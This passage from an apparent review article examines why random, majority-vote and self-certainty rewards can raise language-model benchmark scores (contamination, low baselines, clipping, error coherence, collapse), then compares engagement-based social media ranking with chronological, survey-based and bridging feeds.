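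*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for stored answers inside versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on rewards unrelated to reasoning quality. During training on incorrect rewards, the probability the model assigned to the MATH-500 answers rose, while the probability it assigned to the full text of question and answer fell. In Llama, both fell. This suggests that training strengthened Qwen's link from familiar questions to their answers but made the model worse at predicting text in general.

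They traced the link to layers 18 to 20 of the network, which seem to trigger retrieval of a stored answer. Restoring the original weights in part of those layers cut accuracy on apparently leaked MATH-500 questions from 98% to 86%. Accuracy stayed at 70% on the questions they examined from the newer test.

A more selective experiment gives a rough idea of how many gains depended on this link. Yan and colleagues took 128 MATH-500 questions that the model answered wrongly before training and correctly afterward. They used a detector that flagged 79 of them as likely cases of retrieval, and weakened the relevant part of the network for those 79. The model then got 19 of the 128 wrong again. The detector flagged no questions from AIME 2025.

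This intervention undid about 15% of the gains. Memorization probably accounts for more than that, because the stored information seems to be spread over many layers. But Yan and colleagues treated every question that went from wrong to right as leaked, which assumes part of what they wanted to show.

### A low starting score

A model can also appear to improve because researchers underestimated its starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including "Spurious Rewards", with official and standardized evaluations. Most of the papers reported lower starting scores than those evaluations, and in several cases the trained model scored worse than the original model did when tested properly. Better prompts, sampling settings and methods of extracting the answer from the output could have produced such gains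 without any training.

Shao and colleagues' own data support this. They tried other prompts on the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the highest score came from a paragraph of "Lorem ipsum", the meaningless Latin that designers use to fill a page. The table compares the trained models with the untrained model under three of the prompts.

| Prompt for the untrained model | Starting accuracy | Gain left for random rewards | Gain left for correct rewards |
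| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default | 49.4% | 21.4 | 29.1 |
| A prompt from another research project | 63.2% | 7.6 | 15.3 |
| Meaningless Latin | 68.8% | 2.0 | 9.7 |

Random rewards achieve 74% of the gain from correct rewards when measured against the default prompt, but 21% when measured against the Latin prompt. The Latin prompt is a favorable example, since other meaningless prompts didn't always help. Still, using an ordinary prompt as the baseline removes almost two-thirds of the apparent gain from random rewards.

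Wu and colleagues found the same problem with the chat template, the standard text that marks who is speaking in a conversation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had not been trained on conversations, and adding the template greatly lowered its score. Much of its later improvement came from adapting to the template, and its final score was close to its original score without one.

The scorer could read an answer in 78.9% of replies with the default prompt and 84.1% with the Latin one. That 5-point difference explains only part of the 19-point difference in accuracy.

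### Gains without help from clipping

If clipping produced the effect, random rewards should do little when clipping rarely happens. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with nearly the same settings and found that clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it, the opposite of what Shao and colleagues had seen on average.

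Chen and colleagues also calculate that, with these settings, the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. They conclude that clipping supplies no useful learning signal. This calculation is weaker evidence than the experiment because the unclipped part averages zero under random rewards, so a much smaller correction in a constant direction could still matter after hundreds of updates.

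The model's replies became less varied with clipping and more varied without it, but accuracy could improve in both cases. Making a model more consistent helps if its usual answer is right, but can entrench mistakes if it isn't. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder AIME problems, its accuracy fluctuated without improving much.

Two stronger models, QwQ-32B and a version of Llama trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, did improve on those problems. Without clipping, random rewards raised the Llama model's MATH-500 accuracy from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, before training became unstable and accuracy collapsed. So the effect isn't unique to Qwen. Contamination may also have contributed, because Chen and colleagues say that the original Llama and DeepSeek-R1 had both shown signs of having seen MATH-500. But a smaller Qwen-Math model, which may have seen the test too, didn't improve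 as much, so contamination alone wasn't enough to produce the larger gains.

Chen and colleagues propose that stronger models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. Suppose *n* of the *G* replies in a group are correct. Compared with correct grading, random rewards cost the correct replies an average of

*n*(*G* − *n*)/*G*

in total reward above the group average. With 16 replies, the loss is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. This may explain why training is steadier for models that are usually right. It can't explain why they improve, because the loss is exactly the advantage that correct grading would have given, which leaves an average advantage of zero. The formula also gives a loss of 1.75 when only 2 replies are correct, so a very weak model should suffer as little damage as a strong one.

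### The same answers and the same coin flips

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated the model from its replies, using two checkpoints, or saved versions, of OLMo-2-7B. The earlier one came from the end of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. The later one had trained on another 5 billion tokens of more selective material, including mathematics, in a stage called mid-training.

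Each checkpoint generated a set of replies to arithmetic word problems. The researchers assigned random rewards to the replies and then trained both checkpoints on both sets, with the same rewards for each checkpoint. Each row of the table covers 16 runs.

| Who wrote the replies | Who trained on them | Starting accuracy | Mean gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
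| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set, so the gain depends on the model being trained as well as on the quality of the replies and chance in the rewards.

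The best runs are a misleading measure of the effect's size. When the later checkpoint trained on the earlier one's replies, its best run gained 66.5 points, but the mean gain was 4.5. The other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points on average, less than the earlier checkpoint's mean of 0.6. When the later checkpoint trained on its own replies, the 15 runs other than the best still gained almost 12 points on average, which is better evidence of a difference between the learners.

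Random rewards should produce such a spread. The average update is zero, but each run gets a different sequence of coin flips and drifts in a different direction. Accuracy doesn't change linearly with this drift, so gains and losses needn't cancel out. Clipping could hardly have mattered, because only about 0.24% of training steps in Mao and colleagues' main experiments contained any token outside the clipping range.

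Memorized answers can't explain these gains either, because the researchers generated the problems themselves. But the later checkpoint had seen similar problems during mid-training, so it may have already known how to solve them.

### Training on questions that make no sense

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens and again gave random rewards. In one version, they kept the instruction to solve a math problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line, and in the other they made the whole prompt random. They ran each version 32 times from a checkpoint at the end of mid-training, then tested the resulting models on real problems with the normal instruction.

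The checkpoint's accuracy started at 20.5%. With the instruction, the best run finished at 68.5%. Without it, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% in every run, even though training without the instruction changed the model's weights about as much as training with it. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, although Shao and colleagues had found little benefit from random rewards in Llama models.

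The model could not have learned arithmetic from these prompts, because they contained no problem to solve. The instruction probably led it to write text formatted like a worked solution, and some of the random updates happened to make that behavior more reliable. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have learned only a better way of producing answers. They cut off every reply at 96 tokens, so the model could also have raised its score by learning to finish sooner.

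### Three stages of response

Mao and colleagues repeated the training with correct and with random rewards on 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. They describe three stages:

- Dormant: early in pre-training, after 34 billion tokens, neither reward helped. The mean gains were 0.4 points from correct rewards and 0.5 from random ones.
- Receptive: at the end of pre-training, correct rewards raised accuracy from 2.5% by an average of 79.5 points, but random rewards added only 4.3.
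- Autodidactic, or self-taught: shortly after mid-training began, random rewards added an average of 26.8 points to a starting accuracy of 13.5%.

Starting accuracy is a poor indicator of these stages. Two checkpoints both started at 3.5%, but their best runs with correct rewards reached 8.5% and 55%.

The third stage is less reliable than its name suggests. The average gain of 26.8 points came from four of eight runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across the 12 mid-training checkpoints, the mean gain from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to 26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. A smaller model, SmolLM2-1.7B, did not reach this stage at any checkpoint tested. On programming problems and questions about invented facts, large gains from random rewards also came later in training, but the timing varied by task.

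### Running a random-reward control

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the low starting score explains the most of the 21.4-point gain. Other prompts recovered between 6 and 19 of those points without training. More frequent code could account for about 10 points, and the experiment on stored answers undid about 15% of the newly correct replies. These shares can't be added up because they overlap, since a better prompt may work by getting the model to write code or recall an answer.

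None of this explains the gains on newly generated problems, which depend more on the state of the starting model and on chance differences between runs. Clipping may have steered Shao and colleagues' runs toward behaviors the model already had, but later experiments show that random rewards can help without clipping. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* nevertheless presents clipping bias as the explanation, although the first version left the exact mechanism to future work.

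In every case, the random reward contained no information about which answers were right. A rise in accuracy after training on a proxy doesn't show that the proxy is good, because the same training might have helped with any reward. A researcher can measure what the proxy contributed only by repeating the training with random rewards, using the same model, questions and number of updates, and subtracting the gain in that run from the gain with the proxy.

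On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, subtracting the gain from random rewards leaves 7.7 points for correct rewards and 2.7 for incorrect labels. The format reward added 13.8 points, which is 7.6 fewer than random rewards added. On OLMo2-7B, random rewards added at most 0.4 points, so at least 15.1 of the 15.5 points from correct rewards remain. The gain from correct rewards was nearly twice as large on Qwen as on OLMo2 before the subtraction, and about half as large after it.

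One control run is not enough, because at the checkpoint where four of eight runs succeeded, a single run would have missed the effect about half the time. Reporting the best run is also a problem, because identifying it requires the correct answers. Mao and colleagues calculate that choosing among eight runs can add up to three bits of information about correctness, enough to separate one very good run from seven poor ones.

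A reward can also beat the coin-flip control by teaching the answer format faster, without improving the model's mathematics. New test questions, a well-chosen starting prompt and a second family of models would help to reveal this. All the models in these experiments had at most 32 billion parameters, so the size of the effect of random rewards on a frontier model is unknown.

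## When labeling errors cancel out across a batch

A majority-vote reward goes to the replies that give the most common answer. If seven of a model's 16 replies to a math question end in 12, five in 15 and the rest in other numbers, the seven earn the reward even if the correct answer is 15. This reward depends on what the replies contain, unlike a coin flip, but it adds no outside information about which answer is right.

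Training on one such question should therefore only raise the probability of the answer the model already gives most often. *PowerFlow* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this, showing that majority-vote training drives the model toward its dominant answer. If training affected each question separately in this way, the trained model could never be more accurate than its initial majority votes.

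In practice, models can do better than that. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained the small open model Qwen3-4B-Base with majority-vote rewards for 20 steps and tested it on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, almost none of which were in the training data. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of these problems. After training, it was right on 13 of them (about 20%), whereas drawing new samples from the same model would have corrected about 7%. Only three of the 68 majorities that had been right became wrong. Since the model had trained on almost none of these problems, it must have learned something from other questions that carried over.

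### A wrong label among many

Policy gradient adds up the gradients from all the questions in a batch and uses the sum to update parameters that every question shares. In batches of 64 or more, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, so nearly all of the change on a mislabeled question comes from the other questions. Of the questions that Wilson and colleagues analyzed in the first batch, 76 had a wrong majority answer. They estimate that the full update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those 76.

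This works only if the wrong labels don't add up to a direction of their own. To check, we can compare the majority-vote update with the gold update, which comes from rewarding the known answers on the same replies:

vote update = (1 − β) · gold update + *E*,

where *E* is at right angles to the gold update. The number β is called shrinkage, and a moderate amount of it acts like a lower learning rate. The length of *E* divided by the length of the gold update is called misdirection, *R*. If a share ε of the *B* questions in a batch have wrong labels, then

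*R*² = ε · (*s*ₑ²/*s*₉²) · [1 + (ε*B* − 1)ρₑ] / [1 + (*B* − 1)ρ₉].

Here *s*₉ is the typical size of one question's gold gradient, and *s*ₑ is the typical size of the sideways error from one wrong label. Coherence is the average alignment between pairs of questions, written ρ₉ for the gold gradients and ρₑ for the errors. It is 0 if the gradients are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

Suppose that 30% of the labels are wrong, that errors and gold gradients are the same size, and that the gold gradients have a coherence of 0.022. Even this small coherence adds up over many questions. If each gold gradient has length 1, the sum over a batch of 256 has a length of about 41. About 77 of the questions have wrong labels. If their errors are unrelated, the errors mostly cancel and their sum has a length of only about 9, so misdirection is about 0.21. If the errors have a coherence of 0.045,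 their sum has a length of about 18, and misdirection is 0.45.

| Questions per batch | Misdirection with unrelated errors | Misdirection with error coherence of 0.045 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| 256 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| 2,560 | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.43 |

Larger batches remove unrelated errors however many labels are wrong, but they barely reduce errors that point the same way.

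### Comparing the two updates

Each batch gives a noisy sample of the average update. Even two gold updates from different questions had a cosine of only 0.37 to 0.84, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles. To correct for this noise, Wilson and colleagues divided the cosine between a vote update and a gold update by √(*YZ*), where *Y* is the cosine between two gold updates and *Z* is the cosine between two vote updates. Each comparison used separate sets of questions. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, this gives 0.360/√(0.371 × 0.352), or about 1.00.

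Across five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the corrected cosine was between 0.997 and 1.013. Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1. Cosines change little at small angles, so a small uncertainty in the cosine can mean a large uncertainty in the angle. The lower end of the 95% interval was 0.988 for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which is an angle of about 9 degrees. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct it was 0.921, or about 23 degrees, which is about as far as the coherent errors in the table would turn the update in a very large batch.

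The coherence measurements also support this. On Qwen3-4B-Base, gold gradients had a coherence of 0.022 on questions with a correct majority and 0.007 on the others. The errors from voting had a coherence of 0.0004 or less, about the same as gradients from random rewards. Misdirection was 0.43 in the first batch and 0.24 after 20 steps.

These figures exclude questions on which the replies were all right or all wrong, because the gold reward gives no training signal on them. Majority voting still rewards the most common wrong answer when every reply is wrong. Including these questions raised the misdirection in the first batch from 0.43 to 0.75, but the corrected cosine was still 0.985.

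Wilson and colleagues corrupted the gold labels of replies from Qwen3-1.7B-Base to separate the number of errors from their coherence. They flipped some labels at random and others by a rule that marked the longest correct replies as wrong and the shortest incorrect replies as right.

| Share of labels flipped | Corrected cosine, random flips | Corrected cosine, length rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
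| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Flipping each label with probability ε multiplies the average update by 1 − 2ε. With 30% flipped, the average update keeps its direction but is only 40% as long. With 50% flipped, the reward is random and the average update is zero. The length rule trains the model to prefer short replies on every question. Its cosine at 30% was negative, which means that shrinkage exceeded 1 and the update moved the model backward along the gold direction as well as sideways.

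The error rate matters a great deal once errors are coherent, although Wilson and colleagues conclude that the coherence of errors, not the error rate, determines the direction of the update. In their own results, the coherence of the length rule's errors stayed between 0.042 and 0.048 while the cosine fell from 0.77 to −0.13. They also tested a learned reward model, which favors certain kinds of reply on every question. Its errors were more coherent than the length rule's, at 0.054, but its corrected cosine was 0.982, an angle of about 11 degrees. The size of the errors and the direction they share must therefore matter too. The reward model's cosine was still measurably below 1, and a larger batch wouldn't raise it to 1.

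### Gold rewards still end ahead

Although the updates pointed the same way on average, training with gold rewards produced a better model than training with majority-vote rewards. After 20 steps, the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 replies to each MATH-500 problem had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote rewards and to 84.5% with gold rewards. The accuracy of single replies rose by similar amounts, 23.7 points with majority-vote rewards and 26.2 with gold rewards. So training with majority-vote rewards mostly made the model more consistent, and did much less to change which answer won the vote.

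In a shorter comparison, doubling the batch to 512 questions didn't clearly close the gap, so noise within each batch is probably not the main cause. Errors may instead build up from one step to the next. Over nine steps, the average cosine similarity between the errors of different steps was 0.03, compared with 0.40 for gold gradients and 0.001 for random rewards. This small shared component made the errors accumulate slightly faster than unrelated errors would have.

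The model trained on votes also became more consistent in its wrong answers. The gap between its majority-vote reward and its accuracy on the training questions grew from 9 to 15 points, while the gap stayed at 9 to 10 points under gold rewards.

### How an answer locks in

On a single question, voting has a tipping point. Suppose there are two possible answers, the model writes three replies, and each is correct with probability *p*. A correct reply earns the reward if at least one of the other two is also correct, which has a probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)². An incorrect reply earns it with a probability of 1 − *p*². The difference is 2*p* − 1, so correct replies earn more on average only if *p* is above one half. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, calculates that basic policy gradient then changes the correct answer's logit at an average rate of

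*p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1).

If *p* is 0.6, correct replies earn the reward 84% of the time and incorrect ones 64% of the time. Training raises *p*, which widens the difference and raises *p* further. If *p* is 0.4, the percentages are reversed and training lowers *p* toward 0. Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Co-RL* that, for any odd number of replies from three up, training on average moves *p* to 1 if it starts above one half and to 0 if it starts below.

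Chance can reverse this outcome when two answers start close together. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, studied this in November 2026 with multiple-choice questions that had ten options. They trained three models with up to 7 billion parameters, mostly on one question at a time, until one option reached a probability of 95%. In the simplest version of their theory, each option has its own separate logit, and the runner-up wins with probability

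P(*Z* > gap / (σ√η)),

where *Z* is a standard normal variable, the gap is the initial difference between the two leading logits, η is the effective step size and σ measures the noise from sampling votes. A wide gap or small steps therefore favor the initial leader. The winner usually emerges early, long before its probability reaches 95%. In the groups of questions that the researchers kept training for 300 steps, none of the 1,792 decided questions later switched to another answer.

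In a real network the logits share parameters, so lowering the probability of the other options also moves the two leaders. Hwang and colleagues measured these connections before training, and their simulations then predicted the winners better than a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes. When 64 questions trained together, the initial leader won 68% of the time, compared with 83% without sharing. Other questions can therefore overturn a wrong majority, as they did in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, but they can also overturn a correct one. Sharing also changed how often each answer letter won, an effect unrelated to the content of the question.

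Rising average accuracy can hide this kind of damage. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems while models trained on the test questions without the answers. Overall, 21.6% of problems got worse and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. Most of the improvement came from models more consistently solving problems they could already solve. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, although it got worse on 53.8% of the problems. On the problems it ended up getting wrong or doing worse on, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes early in training and almost none in the last third. The stronger Qwen3-4B got worse on only 0.8% of problems, because its majority answers were usually right from the start.

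### From canceling errors to collapse

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could earn a perfect majority-vote reward by answering "0" to every math problem. Every error would then push the model the same way, so the errors wouldn't cancel. It is difficult to explain how a model would come to answer this way from a starting point where the errors do cancel.

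In Ding's model, each question has its own parameter, and all questions share another that moves every answer in the same direction, like a preference for a particular number. Suppose answer A has probability 0.6 on half the questions and 0.4 on the other half. By the formula for three replies, the first half pushes the shared parameter toward A at a rate of 0.048 and the second half pushes it toward B at the same rate, so they cancel.

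Suppose sampling noise nudges the shared parameter toward A, raising the probabilities to about 0.65 and 0.45. The pushes become about 0.07 toward A and 0.02 toward B, so the imbalance grows and can keep growing until every question gets the same answer. If the probabilities had started at 0.9 and 0.1, the same nudge would have produced pushes of about 0.06 toward A and 0.08 toward B, and the stronger push toward B would have corrected the nudge. With three replies, the imbalance grows as long as the typical question's leading answer has a probability below about 0.79.

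The outcome depends on whether the model settles on an answer to each question before the shared preference takes over. With more questions, each gets a smaller share of the training and its answer takes longer to settle, while the shared preference grows just as fast. In one simulation, collapse became likely above about 536 questions. Larger batches reduce the initial imbalance, but this helps only a little because the imbalance grows exponentially. Ding's result is consistent with the measurements of canceling errors because errors can cancel almost perfectly in each early update and still leave a small remainder that can determine the outcome of a long run.

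Ding also tested the theory on a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The task was to identify which of two groups of digits had the larger sum. A version designed without the shared direction never collapsed, and adding the direction back made it collapse. This is good evidence for the mechanism in a small network. The theory is less useful for predicting collapse, because predictions from the initial network were right in only 71% of cases, and most of the errors were missed collapses.

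Language models have also collapsed in longer runs. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models on 1,024 questions per subject. Majority-vote rewards produced lasting improvement only in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on mathematics and science. Qwen2.5-3B improved for a while in science, then collapsed after 500 steps as its replies converged on a single output.

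Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was one of the models that failed to improve, even though Wilson and colleagues measured its corrected cosine at 0.997. The two findings are compatible because the cosine describes only the first update, while Rahman and colleagues trained for hundreds of steps on the same questions. With batches of 64, 500 steps go through 1,024 questions about 31 times, so wrong majority answers can be reinforced many times. Wilson and colleagues ran only 26 steps and drew on a pool of 29,000 questions, so they didn't need to repeat any. They warn that errors may accumulate when questions are repeated.

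An update in the right direction also doesn't guarantee that the model will learn something general. Rahman and colleagues found that, even with correct labels, Llama models quickly reached high rewards on a few training questions but often used reasoning that didn't support their answers. They then trained a base version of Llama-3.2-3B on 52 billion tokens of mathematics and on solutions that showed the reasoning. Majority-vote rewards improved the model after this preparation, but the same preparation with only the final solutions did not help.

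Rahman and colleagues replaced some correct labels with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong, while Llama models did worse once half were wrong. The Qwen result is weak evidence that the errors canceled, since Qwen-Math models can improve even with random rewards.

Self-certainty rewards have a more direct problem. They pay a model for being confident about each next token, measured by how far its predictions are from treating all tokens as equally likely:

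reward = average over tokens of KL(uniform distribution ‖ model's prediction).

Self-certainty training favors confident replies on every question, whether or not they are correct, so the errors share a direction from the start. After controlling for reply length, Wilson and colleagues measured corrected cosines of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen models but only 0.76 and 0.79 for two Llama models. Training collapsed in every setting Rahman and colleagues tested, including with Qwen models, so a high initial cosine did not prevent collapse.

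Taking labels from another model can make the errors less coherent. Yang and colleagues trained models in pairs, using each model's majority answer as the label for the other. Their theory predicts that two models learning at the same rate will both converge on the correct answer if their probabilities of giving it, *p* and *q*, add up to more than 1. A model that is right 20% of the time would lose the correct answer if it trained alone, but can learn it from a partner that is right 90% of the time. Two models that are each right 40% of the time would still teach each other the wrong answer. In the experiments, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell sharply late in training when it used its own votes, but stayed stable when a Llama model supplied them. At the end of training, both models scored about 22 points higher on MATH-500 than they did with their own votes. Pairs that disagreed more often also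 tended to gain more.

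## Engagement ranking compared with feeds meant to serve users better

A model trained on its own votes can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. Critics of social media similarly suspect that a feed trained on clicks, likes and replies may get better at producing them without getting better for its readers.

Platforms, researchers and governments have proposed replacements for engagement ranking, such as showing the newest posts first, favoring conversations between friends, asking users what they want, and favoring posts that appeal across political divides. These are proxies too, and so far none has beaten engagement ranking on every outcome. It does best on time spent and on users' immediate ratings, and worst on political content.

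### Newest posts first

A chronological feed doesn't predict what anyone will like. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave such a feed to some consenting Facebook and Instagram users for three months around the 2020 US election, while others kept the usual ranking. The table combines figures from the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* with estimates of time spent from *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which summarizes what experts from seven large platforms know about ranking.

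| Outcome of switching to a chronological feed | Facebook | Instagram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content from untrustworthy sources | Up 68.8%, from 2.6% of the feed to about 4.4% | Up 22.1%, from 1.3% to about 1.6% |
| Uncivil content | Down 43%, from 3.2% to about 1.8% | No decrease |
| Political content | Up 15.2%, from 13.5% to about 15.6% | Up 4.8%, from 5.3% to about 5.6% |
| Time spent | Down about 20% | Down about 10% |
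| Polarization and political knowledge | No significant change | No significant change |

Facebook users therefore saw less abuse but more unreliable information, and the two changes were similar as a share of the feed. The fall in time spent is bad for the company but could be good or bad for users.

The increase in untrustworthy content is weak evidence for ranking by engagement. Cunningham and colleagues point out that Facebook's usual ranking also used measures of quality, and the chronological feed dropped the whole formula. So the experiment can't show whether ranking by engagement alone would have kept untrustworthy content down. The same problem affects a long-running comparison at Twitter, where users with a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day, but the rate of "marginally abusive" posts was about 8% higher.

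A related experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. This cut content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%, but it also cut political news by more than half, and participants knew less about the news as a result. Reshares came from trustworthy sources more often than from untrustworthy ones, so removing them took away more good information than bad.

Switching off a ranking algorithm may not undo its earlier effects. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithm engaged more and moved toward conservative positions on several current issues. Users who switched away from it showed no comparable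 change. The University of St.Gallen attributes the difference to users continuing to follow accounts they had followed while the algorithm was on. An experiment that only switches ranking off can therefore miss lasting effects of earlier ranking.

*Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a move by Australia's government to make chronological feeds the default. If platforms drop their quality filters along with their engagement predictions, the Facebook experiment suggests that Australians will spend less time on their feeds but see a higher share of unreliable content.

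### Meaningful social interactions

In January 2018, Facebook began to favor posts that produced "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said that the change would improve users' well-being and that people would probably spend less time on the site. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports, based on internal documents, that the company also wanted to reverse a decline in comments, likes and reshares through 2017. The new metric still measured engagement, but it gave more weight to conversation and less to passive viewing.

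An internal point system gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment, message or reshare. Multipliers then adjusted the points for the relationship between the people involved. One BuzzFeed post about race drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing with each other. If every comment counted as significant and none of the shares had text, the post earned as many points as 545,000 likes, before multipliers.

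The measured benefit to users was tiny. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 test in which the new ranking raised the number of people giving the highest satisfaction rating by 0.5%. If 30% of users gave that rating before, about 30.15% would afterward. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and users whom Facebook had kept on the old one for six months.

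Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved, which was what the company wanted.

Publishers and politicians learned what the new formula rewarded. BuzzFeed's chief executive told Facebook that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". A Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had moved its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Nieman Lab (2021) mentions a 2019 report that the change had pushed up articles on divisive topics, and that "angry" reactions dominated many pages.

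This evidence is limited because publishers who had lost traffic had a reason to complain, and nobody ran a controlled experiment on political parties. But the accounts came from several countries, and Facebook's own data scientists reached a similar conclusion, finding misinformation, toxicity and violent content "inordinately prevalent" among reshares. Facebook had earlier surveyed users to help set the weights. KVIA reported that many of them placed little value on having their posts reshared, but reshares still earned at least 5 points.

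In the summer of 2018, repeated surveys also showed that many users thought their feeds had got worse. This is compatible with the small rise in satisfaction, because the test compared users on the new ranking with users on the old one during the same period, and both groups saw posts from the same publishers. If those publishers made angrier posts, both feeds could get worse while users on the new ranking remained slightly more satisfied.

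Facebook eventually reversed part of the change. In spring 2020 it stopped boosting political and health posts for the comments and shares they were likely to gather as people reshared them. Early tests had shown that this reduced false content. When staff proposed doing the same for other posts, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but unwilling to launch it if it noticeably reduced the company's measure of meaningful social interactions. Facebook thus used a measure it had adopted to improve users' experience as a reason to reject a change that might have helped them.

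### Posts that users say they want

Economists distinguish between revealed preferences, which are what people choose, and stated preferences, which are what people say they want. Engagement ranking relies on revealed preferences. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested how much the two differ on Twitter. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that the engagement algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten newest tweets from accounts that user followed. They mixed the tweets together and asked users about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

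Users rated the engagement algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than chronological ones. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They were more hostile toward the other political side and made users feel worse about that side.

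Milli and colleagues then ranked the roughly 20 tweets by each user's own answers and kept the top ten. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than the engagement algorithm's selection, but fewer of them came from the other side. They expressed less hostility toward the user's own side and about the same amount toward the other side. Users' feelings about either side after reading did not differ significantly between the two selections.

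Milli and colleagues avoided most of this problem with a small change to how the ranking broke ties. When several tweets had the same rating, it put those without hostility first instead of ordering them at random. The resulting feed had much less hostility and didn't show users more from their own side. All these rankings chose from about 20 tweets, around half of which the engagement algorithm had already selected, so a platform with more tweets to choose from might get different results.

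*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) found a similar gap among 20 young adults, who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with low-quality posts. Participants considered the feed they built for an imaginary user better and more satisfying than one that maximized engagement. The study excluded people whose choices matched their stated preferences, so it helps explain the gap but can't show how common it is. Another limitation is that participants judged feeds they had built themselves.

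The users in Milli and colleagues' study had rated every tweet, but a platform gets survey answers about only a tiny share of posts and has to predict the rest. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of around 0.2 with users' actual answers. In the earlier model with normally distributed scores, choosing posts by such a prediction would achieve only 20% of the gain from choosing by the answers themselves. An engagement measure could therefore satisfy users' stated preferences better than a survey-based ranking if its own correlation with their answers is above 0.2.

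Workshop participants said that people answer "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" quite differently. A platform that replaces engagement with survey answers therefore has to choose the question that best expresses what it wants for its users. Participants also said that most answers on a five-point scale are 4 or 5.

### Feeds designed to reduce division

The largest test of alternatives across several platforms is Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They recruited 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X and gave them a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds. For six months around the 2024 US election, a control group kept the platforms' own rankings and the rest got one of five alternatives:

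- Uprank Bridging moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic also moved down insults, moral outrage and attacks on people's identity.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced political posts with ones in which liberals took typically conservative positions, or the reverse.
- Diverse Approval replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
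- Add News inserted articles from 95 credible and politically varied outlets, on topics that matched the user's interests.

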